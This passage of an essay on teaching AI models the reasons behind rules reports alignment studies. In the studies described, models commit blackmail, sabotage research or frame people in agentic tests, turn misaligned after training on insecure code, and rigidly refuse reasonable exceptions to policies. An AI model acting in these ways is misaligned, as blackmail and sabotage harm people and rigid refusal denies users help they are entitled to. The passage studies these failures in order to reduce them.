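The documents for this experiment explained why a model shouldn't do such things. They covered how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't assume the end justifies the means, and they drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples were short conversations with one user question, so they looked nothing like the test.

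The researchers used two models from Alibaba's Qwen family that had already learned to chat. One of them explained in the comments on *Model spec midtraining*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, that they wanted to know whether the method would work on finished models. For comparison, they trained other copies only on examples that included written reasoning. This is based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI that teaches models to reason about their developer's rules. The models then took harmful actions at these rates:

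| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then the examples | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the published models and got similar results, with 3% and 11% in the last row. Li and colleagues found that neither the documents alone nor the examples alone came close to these rates. Models trained on the documents and then on examples without written reasoning also did better than models trained only on examples with written reasoning.

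The researchers then varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models that had read the documents did better at every size, and Qwen2.5 needed only about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same result as it did without them. But training Qwen3 on many examples with written reasoning brought misalignment close to zero even without the documents. Neither version had much room left to improve, so the test can't show whether any difference remained. These examples also contained reasons, so the result doesn't show that a model can do as well from behavior alone.

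### More reasons or more rules?

Developers disagree about whether to give a model clear rules or explain the values behind them. A model given the reason for a rule might use it to decide cases the rule doesn't cover. But values can be so vague that they hardly constrain what a model does.

Li and colleagues compared three documents that shared the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another also explained the reasons for them, and the third divided them into many subrules. The versions with reasons and subrules were about equally long, and both led to less misalignment than the rules alone. At least some of the benefit of explanations may therefore come from the added detail.

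Explanations did make models less likely to reinterpret their own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

The no-shoes household could also add subrules, such as "wash muddy feet" and "brand-new shoes may stay on". A guest who followed them would act like one who knew that the household wanted a clean floor, until something happened that the subrules didn't cover, such as someone arriving with a wet dog.

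Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training language models on answers with written reasoning sometimes made them perform worse.

### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic made a related comparison while trying to fix the same kind of misbehavior in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when given the opportunity. It did so 22% of the time, averaged across the three tests.

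The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists a similar temptation. Although every example showed the right behavior, the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts by instructing the AI to think carefully about its role, be transparent and leave final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions before training. The AI resisted in the new transcripts too, but it discussed the ethics of its choice more often. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

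A very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, worked just as well. This set had 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 85 million in the larger set of temptations. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of misaligned behavior. When the researchers left out the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%.

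These results suggest that an AI learns more from an action when the transcript includes good reasons for it. But the transcripts differed in other ways too. The temporary instructions specified particular values, such as honesty and deference to humans, and the rewriting step may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. Comparing them with equally long transcripts that discuss something irrelevant would help separate the effect of reasons from the effect of longer, more careful answers.

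Anthropic's January 2026 constitution applies the same idea by explaining the company's standards for Claude instead of just listing them. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs that include the characters' thoughts and reasons for acting. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

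Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar combination, training Gemini 3 Flash first on documents about its traits and then on chat examples that demonstrate them. The chat examples were effective at making the traits carry over to unfamiliar situations.

### What a few contrary examples can do

Other attempts have had less lasting effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training copies of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave either well or badly. After the copies learned to reason about math and code, the two kinds of documents led to similar results on most realistic tests. Unlike the documents of Li and colleagues, these mostly presented fictional scenarios, although they also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found in *Alignment midtraining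 for animals* (2026) that the advantage from their documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

Baines and colleagues studied this fragility in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can choose the cheapest crews or follow a charter that never mentions cost. The charter requires crews to have the right skills and gives priority to qualified crews with fewer voyages that year. The researchers gave some copies of GLM-4.5-Air texts about dispatchers who maximize profit, and gave other copies texts about dispatchers who follow the charter.

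The researchers then trained all the copies on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the correct choice under the charter. When they tested the copies on cases where the two differed, those given the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while those given the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Many of the documents also included worked cases, so the models had learned from demonstrations as well as descriptions.

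The researchers then replaced 164 of the training assignments, or 2%, with ones where profit and the charter conflicted and the dispatcher chose against the reason in the documents each copy was given. Copies given the charter documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and copies given the profit documents chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time.

This may not be a failure of learning, because the other 8,028 assignments fit both motives equally well, and the only ones that could distinguish the motives all supported the same one. An observer who was told that the no-shoes household cares only about dirt, and then saw 164 guests take off brand-new shoes, would be right to doubt the explanation. But a developer's training data may contain a few mistakes, and the experiment shows how much these could matter when most of the data is ambiguous.

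Explanations did offer some protection when Baines and colleagues repeated the agentic misalignment experiment. They replaced 2% of the good answers in Qwen2.5's training with bad ones. Misalignment rose from 6% to 31% in models trained on the explanatory documents, but it was 65% in models that weren't.

The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. In a version with Gemma 4, after supervised training on ambiguous assignments, copies with the charter documents were 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter than copies without them. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignments, the difference was only 8 points. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it often mentioned the charter's rules, sometimes word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

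Developers can also supply a reason within each example. In earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user later gave harmful answers about unrelated subjects. This didn't happen in their tests when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The code was similarly insecure, but the request gave an innocent reason for writing it.

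The innocent reason limited the harmful behavior to certain situations instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on the educational requests still gave harmful answers when the questions included cues from its training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that even the instruction "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought out a few such answers. So a model can seem, on standard tests, to have learned the innocent reason and still behave badly in new cases that resemble its training.

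### The letter and the purpose of a rule

The text used in ordinary training also includes rules and their purposes. Nunes and colleagues tested whether a rule's wording and purpose both affect language models' judgments of whether someone broke it, as they do people's. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two other models the same old and new stories about shoes, dogs and vehicles that people had judged. Both wording and purpose influenced every model's judgments. For models and people alike, wording had somewhat less influence in the new stories.

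Nobody had published answers for the new stories, so the models weren't repeating published ones. In a later experiment with four newer models, the researchers changed the instructions and reversed the answer scale. The models' average judgments still correlated closely with people's, usually with a correlation of about 0.9.

Models did much worse when they had to decide whether to make an exception. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 people and 13 models about cases like a customer who wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. The store accepts returns only in original condition. Most people would have accepted the shirt, but the models usually refused. They also usually refused to buy flour for a friend's birthday cake if it cost one cent more than the friend's $10 limit.

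Both studies tested GPT-4o, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast. The stories about shoes and dogs state what each rule is for, but the store's return policy doesn't, so a model has to guess that it exists to stop customers from returning shirts they have damaged. The questions in the two studies also differed, since someone can agree that a torn shirt violates the policy and still accept the shirt.

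Agents that act for companies can have the same problem. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes a badly worded policy that seems to offer compensation for a delay only to customers who also want to change their booking. An agent that follows it literally will turn away customers the company meant to compensate. *PolicyBank* proposes letting the agent use feedback from developers to revise its understanding of the policy.

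DiSorbo and colleagues tried training models on people's decisions, either with or without the explanations people had given. They measured how far each model's refusal rates were from people's, in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no decisions | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Decisions with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |

GPT-4o learned much more from 50 decisions with explanations than from 303 without them. Gemini, which was given 303 of each, did slightly better without the explanations. Models trained on explanations from one scenario also moved closer to people's decisions in the other scenarios, with average differences of 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. The explanations clearly contained useful information, but Gemini's results show a model can sometimes learn when to make exceptions from decisions alone.

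### Using a reason without having found it

In the cheese experiment, the researchers wrote both explanations themselves. Nothing in the transcripts favored affordability over America as the reason, so even a perfect learner couldn't have identified the intended one from them. The experiment shows that models can use a reason someone gives them, which is a different ability from discovering one in people's behavior.

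This makes a wrong explanation more dangerous. If a developer mistakenly told a model that the no-shoes household cares about respect, the model might ask every guest in clean, soft sneakers to take them off. The developer couldn't detect the mistake from the recorded visits, and better training methods would only make the model apply the wrong reason more consistently.

Researchers also use a model's behavior to judge which reason it has learned. A preference for cheaper art and transportation fits both a concern for affordability and a dislike of luxury. Researchers could distinguish the two by offering the model a luxury car at the price of an ordinary one. More cases can rule out other explanations, as they can for people, but the evidence is still a record of choices.

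Asking the model for its reason doesn't reliably show why it acts as it does, either. The copies that had stopped following the charter still said they preferred following rules to making a profit. When DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to decide about the flour by considering only consequences, it refused to buy it, citing the chance that the friend would be upset about the extra cent. When they told it to consider virtues instead, it still refused, but now cited a breach of integrity.

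A model may also describe a reason accurately without treating it as its own. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a finished model, showed this difference. Similarly, Hart's observer at the traffic light could report that drivers accept a rule without accepting the rule himself.

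## Do people know the reasons for their own norms?

In the cheese experiment, the models could read a reason that researchers had written for the chatbot's preferences. Most human norms don't come with written reasons, and people learn them from parents and neighbors who may not know the reasons either. If they don't, the group may have no rationale for a learner to recover.

### The fish that pregnant women avoid

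On Yasawa Island in Fiji, women avoid certain seafood while pregnant or breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied these taboos in three villages where reef fish are the main source of protein. They showed 70 mothers a checklist of 17 foods and asked which were taboo during pregnancy. About 87% or more of the mothers named each of these five: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. Most had also named red snapper, which wasn't on the checklist, when listing taboos from memory. Hardly anyone named fruit, yams or cassava.

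The foods most women avoid are also the ones most likely to be poisonous. Microscopic organisms on coral reefs produce ciguatera toxins, which build up along the food chain and reach dangerous levels mostly in large predatory fish. Poisoning can last for months and causes diarrhea, joint pain and a burning feeling on the skin. The toxins can also harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. Villagers can't tell which fish are toxic, and 58% of 60 randomly chosen adults had been poisoned by fish at least once.

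Everyone else eats these species. Most individual fish are safe, and villagers consider moray eel and turtle delicacies. So the taboos apply to the most dangerous species at the time poisoning could do the most harm.

Henrich and Henrich also asked 75 women when they had been poisoned by fish. The rate was about 7% a year for most of their adult lives, 4.8% in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy and 2.7% during breastfeeding. This suggests that the taboos work, but doesn't prove it. The figures rely on memory, and too few women ignored the taboos for the researchers to compare them with the women who followed them. The rate was also lowest during breastfeeding, even though only 52% of mothers considered shark taboo then and only 30% considered turtle taboo. Something besides the taboos probably helped, perhaps that the women's resistance to toxins recovered after pregnancy.

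### What the women said

The researchers asked mothers what would happen to the baby if a woman ate one of these fish, and the study's supplement, *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010), reports their answers. Most of the women expected some harm to the baby's health but disagreed about what it would be. The harms they named included rough skin from shark and smelly joints from moray eel. Many said they didn't know, because they had never heard of anyone eating that fish while pregnant. Some said nothing would happen.

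When asked how they had learned the taboos, 77% of the women mentioned their mothers, 61% their grandmothers and 37% their mothers-in-law. Only 4% mentioned their own experience. 68% could describe a case or two in which breaking a taboo had harmed a baby, but many told the same few stories with different details, and there were no stories about most of the species. Henrich and Henrich conclude that women learn the taboo first and hear about its consequences later.

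The women's explanations for avoiding these fish are closer to the scientific one than "smelly joints" suggests. Villagers know that some fish make people ill and call them *ika gaga*, "poison fish". This category includes moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and red snapper. Shark and turtle belong instead to another category, "big fish" or "sliced fish", which are too large to cook whole. When women listed taboos from memory, 80% mentioned at least one of these categories.

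Most women also said that the community would be angry with someone who broke a taboo, and that people would advise or scold her. More than half the time, they added that someone would explain that she could hurt the baby. So the villagers have a reason for the taboos, the baby's health, and they use it to enforce them. They don't know about ciguatera toxins or exactly what these might do to a fetus. A Yasawan mother could probably accept a toxicologist's explanation as a better version of her own, whereas the farmers in Kerala would have rejected Harris's explanation of why their calves died.

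### A wheel that gets faster

Researchers in Lille, France, tested whether people can improve a technology over generations without understanding it. They built a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each participant in a chain had five attempts to position the weights so that the wheel would roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. The next participant saw the last two attempts and their speeds, then made five of their own.

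In 14 chains of five people, the average wheel speed rose from 124 meters per hour on the first person's last attempt to 146 on the fifth person's. The maximum was about 154. Participants also predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first people in the chains scored 4.6 out of 10 on average, and the last people scored 4.5.

In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. This had no clear effect on how quickly the wheels improved. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's center of mass is at the start. Most theories covered only one of these factors or neither. People who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other worse, probably because the theory limited what they tried.

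A version of the experiment in Lyon led other researchers to conclude, contrary to the Lille team's view, that people's own technical reasoning is important. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) later repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, and the wheels again improved. But they argue that the experiment measures only what people do and can't show how they think.

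People can know the purpose of a practice without knowing how it works. All the participants knew what the weights were for, because the researchers had told them to make the wheel fast, but they didn't know how the weights affected its speed. Similarly, the mothers on Yasawa knew that the taboos were meant to protect babies but not how eating the fish could harm a baby.

In response to the wheel experiment, *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that not knowing how a practice works is mainly a problem when circumstances change. Someone who copies a technique can keep succeeding as long as the situation stays the same, but if the usual materials run out, they may not know which substitutes would work.

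### Explaining a choice one didn't make

How accurately can people explain their own choices? *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* traces this question to a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best, and 40% chose the pair on the far right while only 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

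Later researchers used sleight of hand to test whether people would explain a choice they hadn't made. In the first of these experiments, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then explained their choice while looking at that photograph. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time. Some then gave reasons that applied only to the face they hadn't chosen.

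Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions. They gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey and secretly reversed two of the statements after people had answered. Someone who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor email, for example, would then appear to have agreed that it should. When participants went back over their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. They often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

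In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues described people who seemed to have no reasons for a moral judgment. They told roughly thirty students a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Only about 20% of the students said it was all right. An interviewer challenged the others' reasons, for example by pointing out that contraception made birth defects very unlikely. Many ran out of reasons but still insisted that the act was wrong, a reaction Haidt called *moral dumbfounding*.

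Edward Royzman and two colleagues argued in 2015 that these students did have reasons, but the interviewer hadn't accepted them. In their own studies, most people didn't believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought such an act could be wrong even if it harmed nobody. Once the researchers took both beliefs into account, hardly anyone condemned the act without a reason.

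Most of these experiments study individual choices and opinions, so they bear more on people's motives than on the rationale for a norm. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, but this doesn't mean people are wrong about what a taboo is for. Even the Swedish survey participants who argued against their original position were probably using arguments that other people sincerely believe. A learner could find out from these arguments how people in Sweden justify or oppose government surveillance, but not what a particular participant believed before the trick.

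### Should a learner care about stated reasons?

If people invent reasons after the fact, one could conclude that a learner should ignore their explanations and instead study what they do and what effects their norms have. On Yasawa, a learner that took the "smelly joints" explanation literally would not learn which fish are dangerous. Haidt's students also kept their judgment after giving up the reasons they had offered for it, so those reasons can't have been its only support.

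But people also use reasons to argue about a norm and change it, so stated reasons are a good target for a learner even if nobody thought of them at the time. A woman on Yasawa who tells her neighbor not to eat turtle because it could hurt the baby gives the neighbor a claim to dispute. If a nurse later convinces them both that turtle is safe, they have a reason to drop the taboo. If they keep it and find another justification, an observer learns that the baby's health was not their only reason. This argument is weaker for norms that people seldom discuss.

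Some norms may have no rationale beyond "this is what we do". The only reason to shake hands rather than bow may be that other people expect it. A learner that had to find a purpose for every such norm would probably invent one. In a new case, it could do better by looking at how the group has handled similar ones, since there is no purpose to apply.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) combine parts of all three views in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They compare people to language models, which continue a text by predicting what comes next. In their theory, people recognize what kind of situation they are in and do what someone like them would do there. They call behavior normative if a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. This definition doesn't mention a purpose. They consider the content of most norms largely arbitrary,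 although a norm that began arbitrarily may last because it happens to be useful.

The theory of appropriateness distinguishes explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier version of the theory, also states that people may not know why they follow or enforce implicit norms.

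According to Leibo and colleagues, people often work out their own beliefs and desires by finding plausible reasons for what they have already done. Their clearest evidence comes from patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. When the right hemisphere starts an action, the patient confidently explains it, although the left hemisphere, which controls speech, has no access to the real cause.

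Reasons still matter in this theory, because communities have norms about what counts as a good one. Leibo and colleagues regard rationality as one of these norms and expect it to vary. For example, some academic disciplines prefer logical arguments, while others prefer narratives. A person whose explanation satisfies the people around them has met the group's standards, even if the explanation came after the act.

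One of their examples also shows how a reason can affect what people do. Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. She will probably eat the banana if she remembers either that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him or that eating apples is forbidden. Bob's request matters only in this situation, while the ban will come to mind whenever she sees an apple. An observer who saw only this one choice could not tell which she remembered.

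The theory also challenges inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it explains behavior without assuming that people try to maximize a reward. If it's right, the rewards that IRL infers could still summarize what people do but might not correspond to anything people want. Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains the same facts as reward-based theories and is simpler. The simplicity is debatable, since they assume that everyone's brain contains something like a language model trained on a whole culture.

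### What to do about a new fish

The women's rationale, the local categories and the taboos' apparent function can all give different answers about a food that nobody on Yasawa has considered. Here are four invented cases for a pregnant woman:

| Food | Avoid ciguatera | Protect the baby | Avoid "poison fish" and "big fish" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large fish raised in a tank on pellets | Eat it | Eat it, if she believes it is safe | Avoid it |
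| Small fish, of a kind normally safe, from a reef where several people have just been poisoned | Avoid it | Avoid it | Eat it |
| Swordfish with a lot of mercury but no ciguatera toxin | Eat it | Avoid it | Avoid it |
| Moray eel that has passed a reliable test for toxins | Eat it | Eat it, if she trusts the test | Avoid it |

A woman who believes that moray eel causes smelly joints would still avoid the tested eel, unless she thought the toxin caused them.

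The swordfish also shows that the function of the taboos can be uncertain. "Avoid ciguatera" is an outsider's description of what they do, but "avoid anything in seafood that could harm a fetus" also fits them, and it would rule out the swordfish too. Because the taboos developed with no mercury-rich swordfish around, comparing them with a list of toxic reef fish can't show which description is better.

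About 19% of the women also considered freshwater eel taboo during pregnancy, although it isn't toxic. Henrich and Henrich think these women had heard conflicting advice and extended the taboo from moray eel, which villagers see as a similar animal. As this explanation predicts, these women also agreed less with the others about the rest of the checklist (87% compared with 93%). Someone who knew only that the taboos protect babies could easily make the same mistake.

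On Yasawa, a learner should probably follow the women's rationale, which is that they want healthy babies, and use what scientists know about toxins such as ciguatera to help them. The same rationale is a reason to avoid mercury, which a learner that cared only about ciguatera would ignore.

The choice is harder when people would not accept the function as a reason. Sikuani women in Colombia avoid many large, carnivorous and sharp-toothed fish during pregnancy. They associate these fish with disease caused by *ainawi*, spirits that protect aquatic animals. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* suggests that the avoidance may be related to pesticides and heavy metals, which accumulate in carnivorous fish. In a ceremony called the prayer of the fish, the Sikuani ask the spirits to protect people who eat aquatic animals. If they came to believe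 that the ceremony also protected pregnant women from these fish, they would no longer have their own reason to avoid them, but the ceremony would not remove the heavy metals.

A learner that followed only the function would keep telling the women to avoid the fish, for a reason they might not share, while one that followed only their reason might help them eat something harmful. It could instead tell them about the heavy metals and let them decide, since they may care about both the spirits and the metals. Explaining the hidden function wouldn't work in every case. If the Awá's rules about feathers serve only to show who still enforces the rules, almost any other arbitrary rule would work as well, but the Awá would be unlikely to accept a replacement on those grounds.

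A learner often won't know a norm's function, so it shouldn't drop the norm just because the stated reason turns out to be false. If it found that moray eel doesn't cause smelly joints and told pregnant women to eat it, the eel could poison some of them. Something similar happened with maize, which many Native American peoples cooked with lye, ash or lime. This releases niacin, a vitamin the body otherwise can't get from the grain. Europeans adopted maize without this step, and pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency, spread among poor people who ate little else. Europeans could have prevented it by understanding the step or just copying it.

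### When members give different reasons

People can agree on a norm but disagree about the reason for it, like the four housemates who all wanted visitors to take off their shoes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*.

Women in rural Cambodia gave more varied reasons for their food taboos than the mothers on Yasawa, according to *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit*. They attributed 69% of the avoidances to the mother's health, 21% to the health of the fetus or infant, 4% to tradition and 2% to breast milk production. These figures count avoided foods rather than women, so some of the variation comes from women who gave different reasons for different foods. The most common reason changed from the baby's health during pregnancy to the mother's health after childbirth.

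Suppose a new food would help a mother recover from childbirth but might upset a breastfed baby. A woman who avoids certain foods for her own health might eat it, while one who avoids them for the baby's sake might not. A woman who follows tradition might want to know what her own mother would have said. A learner that weighted each reason by how common it is would produce a compromise that perhaps none of the three would accept.

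A learner advising one woman can use her own reason, but a learner planning meals for a maternity ward has to choose between reasons, and the most common one may not come from the best-informed people. On Yasawa, villagers recognize certain *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women", as experts on childbirth and medicinal plants. In two of the villages, Henrich and Henrich asked everyone over seven to name them. One woman received 60 nominations, while 111 villagers received none. Almost a quarter of the mothers there said they had learned food taboos from wise women. A learner that counted every villager's explanation equally would ignore the villagers' own views about who knows best.

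## What evidence besides behavior can identify a reason?

Besides recording behavior, an observer can ask people questions, read what they have written about their norms, live with them, or look for situations where people would act differently depending on their reasons. Henrich and Henrich, for example, found out who Yasawa's wise women were by asking the villagers, since a record of what people eat would not have shown it.

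### Cases in which the reasons disagree

Someone who wants to know why the household bans shoes could send a friend to the door in brand-new sneakers. This is a contrast case, where rival rationales call for different actions. A few such visits can reveal more than another thousand in dirty shoes, as the calculations for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) showed. Observers can sometimes find contrast cases without staging them. Harris found one in Uttar Pradesh, where farmers had more use for oxen than in Kerala.

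Before staging a contrast case, an observer has to know what to vary. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a robot works this out from how people demonstrate a task. If a feature hardly varies across demonstrations, people are probably controlling it on purpose. If it varies widely, the demonstrations leave unclear how much it matters, so the robot asks about it. These targeted requests recovered people's rewards significantly better than random ones. But a feature can also stay the same because people never had occasion to change it. Every recorded visitor wore dirty street shoes, so a learner that relied on variation alone might never ask about clean ones.

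Preference data has a similar gap when raters see only secular answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that language models often produce such one-sided sets. They had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among four replies to everyday requests, three of them selected to express different values. In every country, some people leaned toward traditional values and others toward secular ones. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

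Asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised this figure to 60%. The researchers then tested whether models could learn a chosen value from ordinary sets of answers and from these diverse sets, using GPT-4o in place of the human raters. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets hardly changed, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the diverse sets beat the original model on the chosen value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

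A rater who picks a religious reply may share the faith or may find the reply warmer. Developers can narrow down the reason by comparing replies that differ in only one respect, as linguists compare "rip" and "lip". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good and then rewrite answers to change one quality at a time. It also uses pairs that differ only in unimportant ways, labeled as ties. Training on both kinds of pairs improved a reward model's average accuracy on a standard test by up to 5.4%. But the method relies on a language model to pick the important differences in advance, whereas linguists rely on native speakers' judgments.

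Some contrast cases would be wrong to stage, such as serving an untested moray eel to a pregnant woman on Yasawa to see whether her neighbors object. Even harmless breaches can upset people. In the 1960s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students act like polite lodgers in their own family homes for up to an hour. Many of the families were bewildered or angry and demanded an explanation. The breach made people talk about a norm they had never needed to state, but it required misleading them. Researchers can describe a case instead, as Levine and colleagues did with Hank and the rich stranger, but then they learn what people say someone should do, which may differ from what those people would do themselves.

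### Asking for the reason

Zhang and colleagues later collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, and raters explained their choice in 44% of them. One rater preferred an answer for its measured advice and for recognizing that children develop at their own pace. Without the explanation, the choice would also have been consistent with a preference for longer answers. Data like this is expensive, since the raters earned $28 to $90 an hour.

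Explanations and behavior can each supply what the other lacks. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses language to tell a robot what is important and demonstrations to show it how to do the task, because neither is enough alone. In the no-shoes household, a learner could infer from the record of visits that dirt and disrespect had a combined weight of 3.94, but not how to divide that weight between them. If the hosts say they care only about dirt, a learner that believes them can put all 3.94 on dirt, though it could not have calculated that number from their words alone.

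Explanations can also show whether a model that agrees with people does so for the same reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers for which experts had recorded their choices and reasons. A language model split each expert's explanation into separate points. Other models then judged the same pairs and listed five reasons each, and the researchers measured what share of the experts' points these reasons covered.

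In one example, a user wanted ads of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts rejected one answer because it was too long, used hashtags and never mentioned the product. They also noted that the better answer left out part of the message. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same answer as the experts, but o3 gave three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini gave none and praised the emojis. Overall, the best of 19 models covered only about 40% of the experts' points.

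Training a model only to reach the experts' verdicts made it cover fewer of their reasons:

| Training | Experts' points covered, general tasks | Experts' points covered, creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 24% |
| Verdicts only | 21% | 17% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37% | 25% |

In the last version, a model earned a high reward only if both its verdict and its reasons matched the experts'. On two other tests, it judged answers with an average accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 80.3% for a model rewarded for verdicts alone. But a model could learn to list the experts' reasons without using them to reach its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. People's explanations can also differ from what actually influenced them, as the experiments with swapped photographs showed.

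### A graph of values

A short explanation of one choice may not go very deep. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview people about their values. They call the method moral graph elicitation:

1. A participant reads a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
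2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what the reply should take into account. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, it may ask what good the rule protects or when the participant has lived by it.
3. The chatbot turns the answer into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant can edit.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one card's value to another's. Participants say whether the person in the story has become wiser.
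5. If most of them say yes, an arrow connects the first value to the wiser one. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. Together, the participants produced a graph with 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 97% ended up with a values card, including people who began with statements like "Abortion is murder". About 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had a fair place in the graph.

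The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages. A value ranks higher if people consider it wiser than other values that already rank high. This can give weight to experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand. In 60 of the interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. They most often described the value "informed autonomy", which rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part but fell slightly in a simple vote count. On Yasawa, a ranking like this might give the wise women's explanations more influence.

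However, the interviews steer people toward a certain kind of answer. The designers don't count rules as values, so someone who opposes abortion because scripture forbids it has to come up with a different answer. Participants approve their own cards, which meets Harris's test for an emic account, but the designers chose what a card can contain. Klingefjord and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4's stories may sway people's votes.

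The researchers mixed in cards written for other questions to test whether the values carry over to new situations. Participants endorsed these cards 38.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for cards written for the question they had picked. The values may apply widely, but the program had selected cards similar to each participant's own, and cards vague enough to suit any question would produce the same result. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study can't show how a model would act on it.

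They also don't know how well the method would work in very different cultures, where even a simple rating scale can cause problems. *Culture is Everywhere* (Cha et al., 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese participants preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. The same score could therefore mean different things in different countries.

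### Reasons people have already written down

People justify, excuse and argue about what they do even when no researcher asks them to. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) collects passages from many kinds of text in which someone uses a moral value to support a demand. An example would be "Take off your shoes and show some respect for your grandmother's house," which contains both a rule and a reason for it. A record of visits would show only whether people took off their shoes.

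An early attempt to learn norms from text used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns, and trained models to tell whether the behavior in a sentence was proper. The best model classified 90.8% of new sentences correctly, compared with 81.8% for 20 human volunteers.

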